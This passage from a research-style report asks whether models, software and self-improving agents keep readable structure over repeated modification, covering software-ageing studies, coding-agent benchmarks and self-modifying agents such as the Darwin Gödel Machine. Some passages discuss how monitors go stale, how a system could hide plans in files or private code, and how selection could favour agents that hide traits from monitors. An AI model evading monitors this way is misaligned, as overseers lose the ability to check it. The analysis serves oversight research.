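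This is why we can't infer from the 500-million-year-old gut network how many updates a circuit can survive, or from the yeast example when a model's mechanism will be replaced. Researchers would have to measure those rates in chains of models.

### Which predictions carry over

The most secure prediction is that tests of behaviour alone will not preserve a mechanism over a long chain of modifications, mainly because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. The yeast case shows that a lineage can replace one mechanism with another while every intermediate form still works. It also suggests looking first at computations that have a backup, which should be easier to replace because the model can lose one route while the other still works. If that is right, GPT-2's backup attention heads should make its number circuit more likely to drift than its distilled student's, provided the two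 models receive comparable training.

A connection cost, such as an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of connections, should help preserve separate paths if developers keep using it in later rounds. There is little reason to expect the same from ordinary weight decay. Modules may also last longer when training switches often between tasks that reuse the same skills than when it moves through a sequence of unrelated tasks, but the results with alternating targets make this prediction much less certain.

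The simulations do not imply that language models will lose their specialised neurons as soon as training settles on a fixed goal. Gradient updates may leave those neurons unchanged, and Han and colleagues found specialisation without the pressures that were necessary in the simulations. The simulations also do not imply that a modular language model will adapt twenty times faster than a non-modular one. The retina result comes from small networks whose old and new tasks had exactly the same parts, and sparsity may explain much of the gain.

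Kernels give the weakest basis for prediction. Many behaviours depend on the 17 components that appeared in all six of Llama-3.2-3B's task circuits, but an update can change all 17 together and adjust the rest of the model to match, so they may not be conserved. Even if they stayed fixed for a hundred updates, it would be hard to say what each one does because they are involved in so many tasks.

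## Does software keep its structure when it is modified again and again?

People change software deliberately, one version after another, and usually record every change. In these respects, software resembles a chain of models more closely than an evolving species does. Programmers have also tried for decades to keep their modules separate, and researchers have measured how well they succeed.

### Modules that hide decisions

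In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas says that each module of a program should contain all the code that depends on one design decision that is likely to change. Programmers more often give each module one step of the processing, which can divide the program very differently.

Suppose a program reads sales records, sorts them by date and prints a report. Dividing it by steps gives a reader, a sorter and a printer, and all three contain code that looks for the date in the third position of a record. If a new field moves the date to the fourth position, someone has to edit all three. Under Parnas's rule, only one module would depend on the record layout, and it would supply dates to the others, so only that module would need editing.

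A modularity score such as *Q* is calculated from the current connections, whereas Parnas's rule depends on which changes come later. A division into modules can therefore suit one series of changes but not another. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1999) gives an example from telephone exchanges. Much of the original software was built on the assumption that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, which was no longer true once mobile phones arrived.

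Parnas describes two causes of software ageing. The first is that nobody changes the program. One that Parnas wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. The second is that people change the program without understanding its design, which Parnas calls "ignorant surgery". After such a change, a reader has to know both the original rules and the exceptions to them. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. The program also grows, because adding new code is easier than altering old code that nobody fully understands.

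Parnas thinks that software inevitably ages, because designers can't foresee every change, but that maintenance can slow and partly reverse the ageing. Programmers can rewrite the documentation, gather related code into proper modules while they make other changes, and replace sections not worth saving. He bases these claims on experience rather than measurement.

### A law that is hard to test

Lehman (1996) states as a law of software evolution that a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to maintain or reduce its complexity. Each adaptation adds dependencies between parts of the program, and these build up without any overall plan.

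The word "unless" makes the law difficult to refute. If a program becomes simpler, a defender of the law can reply that somebody must have done the necessary work, so a fair test has to measure that work separately. Researchers have plenty of data for such a test, since some open-source projects have records of every code change for more than 15 years, according to *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013). But *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed over 40 years of work and found that researchers still dispute whether Lehman's laws are valid.

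### Fifteen years of a telephone exchange

Eick and colleagues had the complete change history of a system for telephone exchanges, with about 100 million lines of source code that more than 10,000 developers had worked on over fifteen years. They defined code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. Decayed code can still work correctly. Their main analyses cover one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files.

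In well-separated code, most changes stay local. The share of changes that touched more than one file fell during early development to under 2% in 1989, then rose to over 5% by 1996. To find out whether changes also crossed module boundaries, the researchers drew maps that placed two modules close together if developers often changed them together. The map for 1988 showed two clusters, one of 11 modules and one of 26. They measured how far apart the clusters were with

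separation = distance between the centres / √(spread of cluster 1 × spread of cluster 2)

where the spread is the average squared distance of a cluster's modules from its centre. For 1988 this gives 2.78 / √(0.355 × 0.526) = 6.43. By 1989 the separation had dropped to 3.77, and by 1996 to 3.56.

The two measures date the damage differently. Most of the merging took place in 1989, when changes that touched several files were rarest. Over the next seven years such changes became more common, but the clusters moved little. Each map includes all earlier changes, which would hide some of the later movement. Even so, the history looks more like one large disruption followed by slow decline than like steady decay. Eick and colleagues add that some of the trend may only reflect the subsystem's growth.

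It is also unclear how much harm the lost modularity did. The best model for predicting which modules would have faults used the number, size and date of past changes, with a change's influence roughly halving each year. Adding a module's size or complexity did not improve the predictions. Neither did adding how often it changed together with many other modules, although the researchers suspect the size of the changes concealed this effect. In a small sample of 54 new features with recorded working hours, those that changed more files took more effort.

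Overall, they found persuasive evidence of some decay but wrote that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking". A program that had decayed beyond repair would not have had fifteen years of changes to study, and they acknowledge that their result is unsurprising for a successful product to which developers could still add features.

### Mozilla became more modular again

Developers can also restore lost structure or add missing structure. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) compares the Linux operating system with the web browser Mozilla, using tables with a row and a column for every part of a program and a mark wherever one part depends on another. The first version of Mozilla, which came out of proprietary development, was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular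 than both the old one and Linux.

This is one redesign of one product, and the paper calls its results exploratory. But it contrasts usefully with the fungal protein ring, where removing a dependency would take rare mutations. Mozilla's developers could read the dependencies in the source code, decide which they didn't want, and remove many of them in a single project.

### Coding agents that extend their own programs

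AI agents now write and maintain programs, which allows a more controlled experiment. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages, with three to eight per problem. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications described only what the program must do, so the agent had to choose the program's internal structure. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections.

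The researchers' measure of structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

where *CC* is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. In simple code, it is one more than the number of yes-or-no branches. Then

erosion = mass of functions with *CC* above 10 / mass of all functions

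Take a program with two functions, and suppose that an agent adds a feature by inserting six branches and 11 lines into the first.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | *CC* 8, 25 lines, mass 40 | *CC* 14, 36 lines, mass 84 |
| Function B | *CC* 4, 16 lines, mass 16 | *CC* 4, 16 lines, mass 16 |
| Erosion | 0 / 56 = 0 | 84 / 100 = 0.84 |

If the agent had put the six branches in a new function, every function would have stayed below the cut-off and erosion would still be 0. The cut-off makes the score unstable for small programs, because a single branch that takes a function from 10 to 11 can move most of the mass above it.

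The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The researchers tested 15 models and compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 versions of each repository.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
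| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and no shared helper function.

The difference in average erosion between agents and repositories is convincing, partly because it hardly depends on the choice of repositories. Hobby projects averaged 0.33 and the most popular projects 0.37. The difference in rates is harder to interpret because an agent's step is a whole new stage of the problem, while a repository's is the gap between two sampled commits, which might contain one small correction or months of work. Most of the repositories were also established programs, whereas the agents started from scratch.

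The figures for human-maintained repositories are also a rough test of Lehman's law. Erosion rose in only slightly more than half of these repositories, so complexity does not always concentrate in a few functions when people maintain a program. The data don't show how much effort the other projects spent on preventing erosion.

### What prompts change, and what they don't

In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to satisfy the specification and added "That is all you need to do." The 77% figure therefore applies to agents that nobody had asked to write maintainable code. They also began each stage without their earlier reasoning, much like the maintainers Parnas describes, who don't know the original design.

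Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The table gives average erosion and, in brackets, the share of stages that passed every test.

| Model | Plain prompt | Habits to avoid | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 (11.2%) | 0.42 (11.2%) | 0.55 (8.2%) |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 (10.7%) | 0.28 (9.2%) | 0.39 (9.7%) |
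| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.29 (8.2%) |

The list of habits cut average erosion by 34% to 58%. But the agents mostly started from cleaner code and then let it deteriorate about as fast as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last when it was given the list of habits. With only three models, this exception leaves some doubt about the general conclusion that prompts don't affect the rate of deterioration. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average, and GPT 5.5 passed noticeably fewer stages.

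The newest models in the study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the spring of 2026, and their developers have since released more capable ones. The tested models don't show a common trend that would help predict how the newer ones behave. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

Erosion was also a poor predictor of failure. Its correlation was −0.02 with the share of tests passed at the next stage and 0.17 with the cost of that stage. The program's total length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. In the telephone system, too, measuring complexity did not improve predictions of faults. Both studies give much stronger evidence that structure decays than that the decay causes errors. However, the programs in SlopCodeBench had at most eight stages, and the damage may take longer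 to have an effect.

### A changing scaffold around a fixed model

An AI agent's scaffold is also software, and its developers change it unusually fast. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that five open-source scaffolds for coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, with the same language model on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks.

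The scaffold grew considerably, but the share of bugs fixed did not improve by a statistically significant amount, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs (a correlation of 0.44) but used more tokens, while those that deleted more code tended to use fewer. This fits Parnas's description of programs that grow because adding code is easier than revising it.

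With 50 tasks, fixing one more bug raises the score by two percentage points, so the study could have missed a small gain. Developers may also have designed later releases around newer models, in which case keeping an old model fixed would understate the benefit. The performance figures don't show whether the scaffold's own modules became more entangled.

The scaffold's division into modules helped identify which changes were risky. Changes to the code that communicates with the model, or that decides what text the model sees, were most often associated with worse results. Changes to security and extensions were usually harmless. Every specific regression the researchers describe had passed the project's automated checks, because those checks tested the code and not how well the agent performed with it.

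Scaffold updates leave the weights unchanged, but they can still affect a monitor that reads activations. If a release rewrites the standing instructions or shortens the conversation history, the same user request produces different activations, and a threshold set under the old scaffold could give a different rate of false alarms. It is therefore sensible to retest monitors after a scaffold update, including one that an agent wrote itself.

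### Who needs the structure?

Lehman (1980) warned against treating the laws of software evolution as laws of nature, because "[p]eople do the work" of changing programs. The people who change a program also have to read it, so tangled modules slow them down and give them a reason to tidy up.

Training has no such feedback. The optimiser calculates an update for every weight whether or not anyone understands the network, so a model could become unreadable without becoming any harder to fine-tune. This would make work harder for auditors, who usually don't control the training. Coding agents are an intermediate case. They have to read the program, but a tangled program mainly raises their token costs, and the correlations in SlopCodeBench suggest that erosion adds little to those costs.

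Fine-tuning resembles "ignorant surgery" in that the optimiser uses no knowledge of the network's design. But the gradient coordinates changes across many weights, so fine-tuning is less likely than an uninformed edit to break something. This coordination does not protect the network's division into modules.

### Owners and interfaces

At one of the organisations working on the telephone system, each developer at first owned certain modules, and a new feature needed work from the owners of every module it affected. Later, each developer owned a feature and edited any module it needed. Ordinary fine-tuning resembles the later arrangement because it can change any weight that helps with the new task. Post-training alters nearly every array of weights, so counting the parts that an update touches, as Eick and colleagues did with files, would reveal little. A better count would include only the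 parts where restoring the old weights would lose the new behaviour.

Training experts separately, or using gradient routing to restrict which weights training on a task can change, restores something like module ownership. Software research gives some reason to expect this to help. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin's *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* describes work arguing that products tend to mirror the structure of the organisations that make them. However, programmers in separate teams also agree on how their modules will communicate. Morrison and colleagues trained their experts separately without any such agreement, and the combined model relied on several experts at once.

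That agreement is the module's interface, the list of operations that other code may ask it to perform. In many programming languages, the compiler rejects code that bypasses the interface to access a module's private data. A transformer's layers have fixed sizes, but no comparable rule restricts their contents. Every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, and training can make a layer use any direction in it.

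Some conventions persist anyway, as Wang's block swaps showed for most instruction-tuned models. But when an update breaks one, as seems to have happened in the code and maths models, the developer gets no error message. Developers could swap blocks after each update to test compatibility, though this would not reveal what the blocks compute.

Concept bottlenecks come closer to a real interface, though their scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. A program has the same weakness if one module starts to rely on an accidental detail of another's output, such as the order of a list, but a programmer can find and remove that dependence by reading the code.

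### Refactoring a network

Refactoring improves a program's structure without changing what the program does. A simple equivalent for the two-unit network described at the start is to rotate its hidden layer back, which restores the separate paths. Ordinary training would not push the network toward this rotation, because it leaves the loss unchanged.

Most methods for preserving a network's structure do not refactor it. Soft anchoring preserves the parent network's tangled parts along with its orderly ones. An L1 penalty can favour separate paths, but during ordinary fine-tuning it competes with the new task's objective.

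A developer could instead alternate the two jobs. After each round of fine-tuning, the developer would train the model to reproduce its own outputs while penalising connections, then check that rare behaviours had survived. There seems to be no published test of this over a chain of updates. The Mozilla redesign gives some reason to think lost structure can be restored, but Mozilla's developers could list the software's dependencies and knew which ones they wanted to remove. In a neural network, researchers would first have to find the important dependencies by ablation, and repeat the search whenever the model changed enough to make the old results unreliable.

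Refactoring also needs somebody with the authority to insist on it. Parnas recommended that organisations let reviewers veto changes that save time now but cost far more later. A reviewer with this power over a model could refuse to release a successor until the monitors built on its parent either pass their old tests or have working replacements. Training still would not favour readable structure, but if losing that structure broke the monitors, the developer would have to replace them before release.

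## What happens when a system modifies itself?

A reviewer can hold back a successor as long as people decide which changes to make and when to release them. A system that modifies itself takes over some of those decisions. What a person can still check depends mainly on what the system changes:

| What changes | Example | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | A new tool for editing files | Every line, and every difference from the previous version |
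| Memory and instructions | Notes on past users, or a description of the agent's own character | The text, but not how strongly it will influence the model |
| Weights | Fine-tuning on data that the model wrote | Outputs, and activations read with tools that may be stale |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to a model's weights as slower but more lasting, and changes to everything around the model as faster and easier to reverse.

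### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes instead of requiring a proof.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights stay frozen. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats five steps:

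1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure analyses the logs of the parent's test attempts and describes one feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a successor.
4. The successor attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
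5. The successor joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in writing it, solve 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% with the original scaffold.

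The archive stores each agent's code and its parent, so a person can start from the best agent and trace every change that led to it. In the SWE-bench run, the changes included viewing files by line, replacing a piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a task before a model picked the best. Two agents on that path scored lower than their parents, which a person could not learn from the final program alone.

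Few fine-tuned models come with such a complete history. The weights also stayed the same, so findings about the model's internals still held, at least for inputs like those researchers had studied. But a list of code changes doesn't show how each one affects the model's decisions, and 80,000 changes would be much harder to read than 80. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic".

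### Do the successors select for readable code?

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) defines improvement as a gain in problem-solving capability, reliability or efficiency. An agent can therefore count as improved even if people can no longer follow its code. Most successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine use a similar standard.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence before each edit. An agent compares its own attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. With a fixed Qwen model, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Selection still depends on the share of tasks solved.

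*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) describes a method for ranking edits before running them. A formula predicts an edit's success from its parent's score and from eight numbers produced by a random projection of the edit's text. This makes even the reason for choosing an edit hard to explain.

The original system could not edit the procedure that proposes changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. On the task of predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the first agent had given its answers in the wrong format. The agents replaced vague instructions to act like a rigorous reviewer with staged checklists and explicit decision rules. A person can follow a checklist more easily than a personality description, so selecting for performance sometimes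 produces readable structure. However, this observation is based on selected examples, and the scores measure only performance.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, the system that comes closest to selecting for readability. ELITE is designed to work without testing successors on tasks. It writes seven separate modifications of the same parent, then its language model reads the code and judges which modifications complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and which are incomplete or overly complex. ELITE combines a compatible set into one successor and keeps that successor if it passes basic checks.

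On 60 tasks from a harder version of SWE-bench, ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, but it had used those tasks to choose its agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which neither system had used for selection, ELITE scored 73.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 63.3%. Penalising needless complexity is a step towards readable code, but the penalty depends on a model's assessment. The main results cover task success, time and cost, but not whether people could understand the final agent.

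Selection could also favour readable code indirectly. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. If modular code is easier to improve, agents with such code should have better descendants, so this rule would favour them even when their own performance is ordinary. Such selection for the ability to change is rare, and ordinary fine-tuning lacks it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the rule makes code more modular.

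Without such selection, the evidence on coding agents is mixed. In SlopCodeBench, complexity usually became concentrated in a few functions. But in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026), agents that repeatedly revised a chip-design program closely matched its existing formatting, naming and comments. These agents were changing a tool rather than themselves, and a consistent style doesn't guarantee separate modules. Still, starting with tidy code may help preserve its structure.

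### Restoring an agent's self-description

Some agents keep a text file that describes their character and load it at every interaction. An agent that edits this file can change its behaviour immediately. A person can undo the edit just as quickly, but the agent may have stored memories in the meantime.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring the file is enough. The original self-description specified careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited version specified short, decisive answers with few caveats. During a memory phase, users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent decided what to store. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

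The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored its answers to five difficult requests, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that remained after the restoration was

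(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift survived, so a reviewer who read only the restored description would have expected careful answers but received fairly decisive ones.

Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept. It had no control agent that went through the same memory phase with the original description, so the users' preference for speed might have produced the same memories and behaviour even if nobody had edited the description. The result therefore shows that memory can outweigh a self-description, but not that the edited description shaped the memory.

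The change was also reversible. Since the weights were frozen, deleting the memories as well would have recreated the original setup. Agents that change only their text and code can be restored if somebody keeps a complete backup and knows which version to trust.

### When a model writes its own training data

A model can modify its weights by choosing what to train on. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues described SEAL, short for self-adapting language models. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. It then fine-tunes on this text with LoRA and answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to better answers.

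Accuracy was 47.0% after training on SEAL's self-edits, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. When the model updated its weights after each passage in a series, its accuracy on questions about earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, although the model did not collapse. The reward counted only answers about the current passage, so training did not favor edits that protected older knowledge.

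The experiment measured the model's answers, not its internals. In the seven-task chain of LoRA updates, forgetting accompanied drift in the activations on a task's own inputs, so the same probably happened here. Unlike in that chain, though, SEAL's model writes the data for each update. Any habit it has, such as a preferred style, can shape every round. The updates may then point in similar directions, which would make drift accumulate faster.

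Pope describes several versions of this worry in a research agenda on AI systems that train their successors. Suppose a model cleans its training data by removing texts it considers implausible. If it is slightly biased against a group, it may remove more of the favourable texts about that group, and the next model will start with a stronger bias. Words could also drift from their ordinary meanings, which would make it harder for people to control the model with instructions or to trust its descriptions of its own work.

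Mixing in old data may help here too. The agenda cites an experiment in which a model kept nearly all its performance on earlier tasks when 1% of the old examples stayed in the training mix. The experiment tested ordinary sequential fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that the model's mechanisms stayed the same.

### The argument that readable learners become unreadable

These experiments are short, so the debate about more capable self-modifying systems relies largely on argument. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* considers a learner whose code is short, elegant and fully understood. Its argument, which the author presents as intuitive speculation, runs as follows:

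1. A fairly short program can be enough to start learning.
2. Good prediction in a complicated world requires a complicated predictor. The AI researcher Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.
3. Knowledge in its most compressed form looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression.
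4. A learner that improves by modifying itself will therefore end up looking like noise, however readable it was at the start.

If this is right, writing an elegant first version does little for safety. But Legg's theorem only concerns how much information a predictor contains. A predictor could contain a lot of information and still be organized so that people can look things up in it, as an encyclopedia is.

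Full compression also makes information harder to revise. To correct one sentence in a compressed file, a person usually has to unpack the whole file. A learner that often revises what it knows therefore has a reason to keep some structure, even if that takes more space. This makes the argument stronger for a system that is short of memory than for one that changes often.

A reply in the comments distinguishes the learning program from the knowledge it acquires. Nobody would write "tires are usually black" into the source code of a learning system, so the program can stay short and readable as its knowledge grows. GPT-3, for example, had complex weights despite its simple training algorithm. But auditors most need to read the learned knowledge, and a readable program doesn't make that easier.

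A 2021 post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, argues from history instead. Computer vision researchers once designed the features that their programs looked for, until networks that learned their own features did better. People still design the architecture and the learning rule, but the post predicts that future systems will redesign these too, and keep doing so as they run. Understanding such systems would take more effort as they grew more complex, but people would be only slightly more willing to make that effort. Interpretability would then fall behind even if each version was understandable in principle.

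The author later described this as a worst case. The post's historical examples show that learned designs often beat designs made by people, but not whether the winning designs are readable. The post's point about speed holds either way. An auditor who needs a month to understand each version will never catch up if a new one appears every week.

### Does safety research assume that structure stays fixed?

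Some safety researchers argue more broadly that interpretability research depends on two assumptions, that the structure of AI systems will remain stable enough for today's techniques to keep working and that this structure can support reliable predictions about safety. Both assumptions may fail if a system can change its architecture, tools or internal representations.

A system can also modify itself by changing the scaffold around the model. Suppose researchers have built a probe that detects planning in a model's activations, and a new scaffold then lets the model keep its plans in a file. The model may now represent only the next step, and the probe may no longer detect planning, even though the system as a whole still plans.

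An optimiser can produce structure very different from what engineers expect. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a programmable chip to distinguish two tones. The resulting circuit relied on some cells that had no wired connection to the path from input to output, apparently through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts. An engineer who read only the wiring diagram would have removed those cells as useless.

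The criticism is right that stability needs evidence, but the assumption that structure stays fixed is not entirely false. Most instruction-tuned models passed Wang's block swaps, and research on frozen probes is designed to measure when old tools fail. Researchers can also adapt tools to a new design, as they did with extra work for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

Moving a plan into a file could make it easier to monitor, because people can read files. That advantage disappears if the system starts writing in a private code, or if the monitoring team never learns that the file exists. An auditor of a self-modifying system therefore needs both tools for reading the model and an up-to-date list of the places where the system can store information.

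### The argument that self-improvement needs separate parts

The opposing view is that self-modification favors modular, interpretable structure, because a system has to predict what an edit will do in order to choose a good one. If changing one part has side effects throughout the system, those predictions are difficult and many edits will fail. A system with parts that it can understand and change separately should find useful edits more often, and over many rounds it should outperform systems without such parts.

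ELITE provides some direct evidence. The average score over three benchmarks was 76.1% when it implemented seven ideas separately before combining them, and 72.1% when it wrote all seven directly into one successor. In one case, it combined one modification's better way of reading a program's output with another's error reporting. Having the ideas as separate, working code seems to have helped. However, the 72.1% figure comes from a single run, and Ren and colleagues tested whether separating ideas helped during the search, not whether the finished agent was modular.

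A commenter on the 2021 post extends the argument to the parts inside a network, which must be legible to one another because one part can use another's results only if they share a format. The more varied and spread out a system becomes, the more it gains from common formats. The system also has to read and write human language, so it must contain components that translate between that language and its internal format. These components might also work elsewhere in the network. For example, researchers have applied a language model's output layer to its middle layers and obtained recognisable words.

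An agent that rewrites its own code has to predict the effects of its edits, but gradient descent does not. SlopCodeBench found only a weak link between tangled code and later failures, which suggests that modular code may help even coding agents only slightly. A capable agent may also tolerate more tangled code than a human programmer would, because it can reread the whole program before every change.

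### Readable to the system or to people?

Even if self-improvement favours parts that the system can understand, people benefit only if they can understand those parts too. They may not be able to, as the two-unit network from the start of this report shows. In its rotated form, the layers still work together perfectly, but neither hidden unit has a simple meaning for a person.

The commenter accepts that people may not be able to read raw internal representations, and relies on the translation components instead. These were trained to produce the next word, so they may reveal little about information that the model uses but never expresses. A self-description is an even weaker translation, as the example of the agent with the restored character file showed.

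At present, scaffold code that is easy for an agent to modify is probably also easy for people to understand in most cases. Today's coding agents learned to program mostly from human-written code with meaningful names and comments. An agent that finds such code easier to edit has a reason to write more of it. This overlap could shrink if later agents train mainly on code written by other agents, or if they work with far more code at once than a person can follow. Such an agent might easily modify a program with 5,000 well-separated modules that would still take a human team years to review.

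There is less reason to expect any overlap in weights. A model that writes its own training data chooses the text, but gradient descent determines how the network stores what it learns from that text. The model could write clear explanations into its training data and still end up with tangled circuits.

### What the proofs cover

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) stresses that such a proof establishes improvement relative to a particular utility specification. The proof does not by itself guarantee that the machine's structure survives repeated changes.

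The proof therefore protects only what the utility includes. If the utility counts only tasks solved per hour, the machine may merge all its modules into one unreadable function if it can prove that doing so raises the utility by 1%. A designer could add a readability score to the utility, but the machine would then preserve the score, which may not match what people can understand.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask instead when a system that keeps changing itself can still learn reliably from examples. Their answer uses the VC dimension, which measures a model family's capacity as the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. For example, rules that answer "yes" when a number falls inside any of *k* intervals have a VC dimension of 2*k*. With one interval, they can fit every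 labelling of two numbers.

A system that can always add another interval can fit any finite set of examples, even random labels. A perfect fit then gives no assurance about new cases. The theorem states that general guarantees of learning survive self-modification if and only if

sup VC(*H*′) < ∞

where *H*′ ranges over all the model families that the system could reach by its own rules for accepting changes. In words, one fixed limit must cover everything the system might become.

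The paper turns this into two conditions for accepting an edit. The new model must belong to a limited-capacity family chosen in advance, and its error on held-out examples must fall by at least 2*ε* + *τ*, where *ε* allows for sampling error and *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. For example, if the old error is 20%, *ε* is 2% and *τ* is 1%, the new error must be 15% or lower. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least *τ*.

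The guarantee assumes that the training and held-out examples are independent draws from one fixed source. A model that writes its own training data can easily violate this assumption. The guarantee also limits capacity but not how hard a model is to read. The original and rotated two-unit networks belong to the same family and compute the same function, so the theorem applies equally to both. Conversely, an endless list of named intervals has unlimited capacity, although a person can read each entry.

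A developer could add a third condition, such as requiring human reviewers to predict an edit's effects correctly before the system may keep it. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, also suggest making transparency one of the criteria for an agent's success. However, if an automated monitor scores transparency, selection can favor agents that hide a trait from the monitor over agents that lack it.
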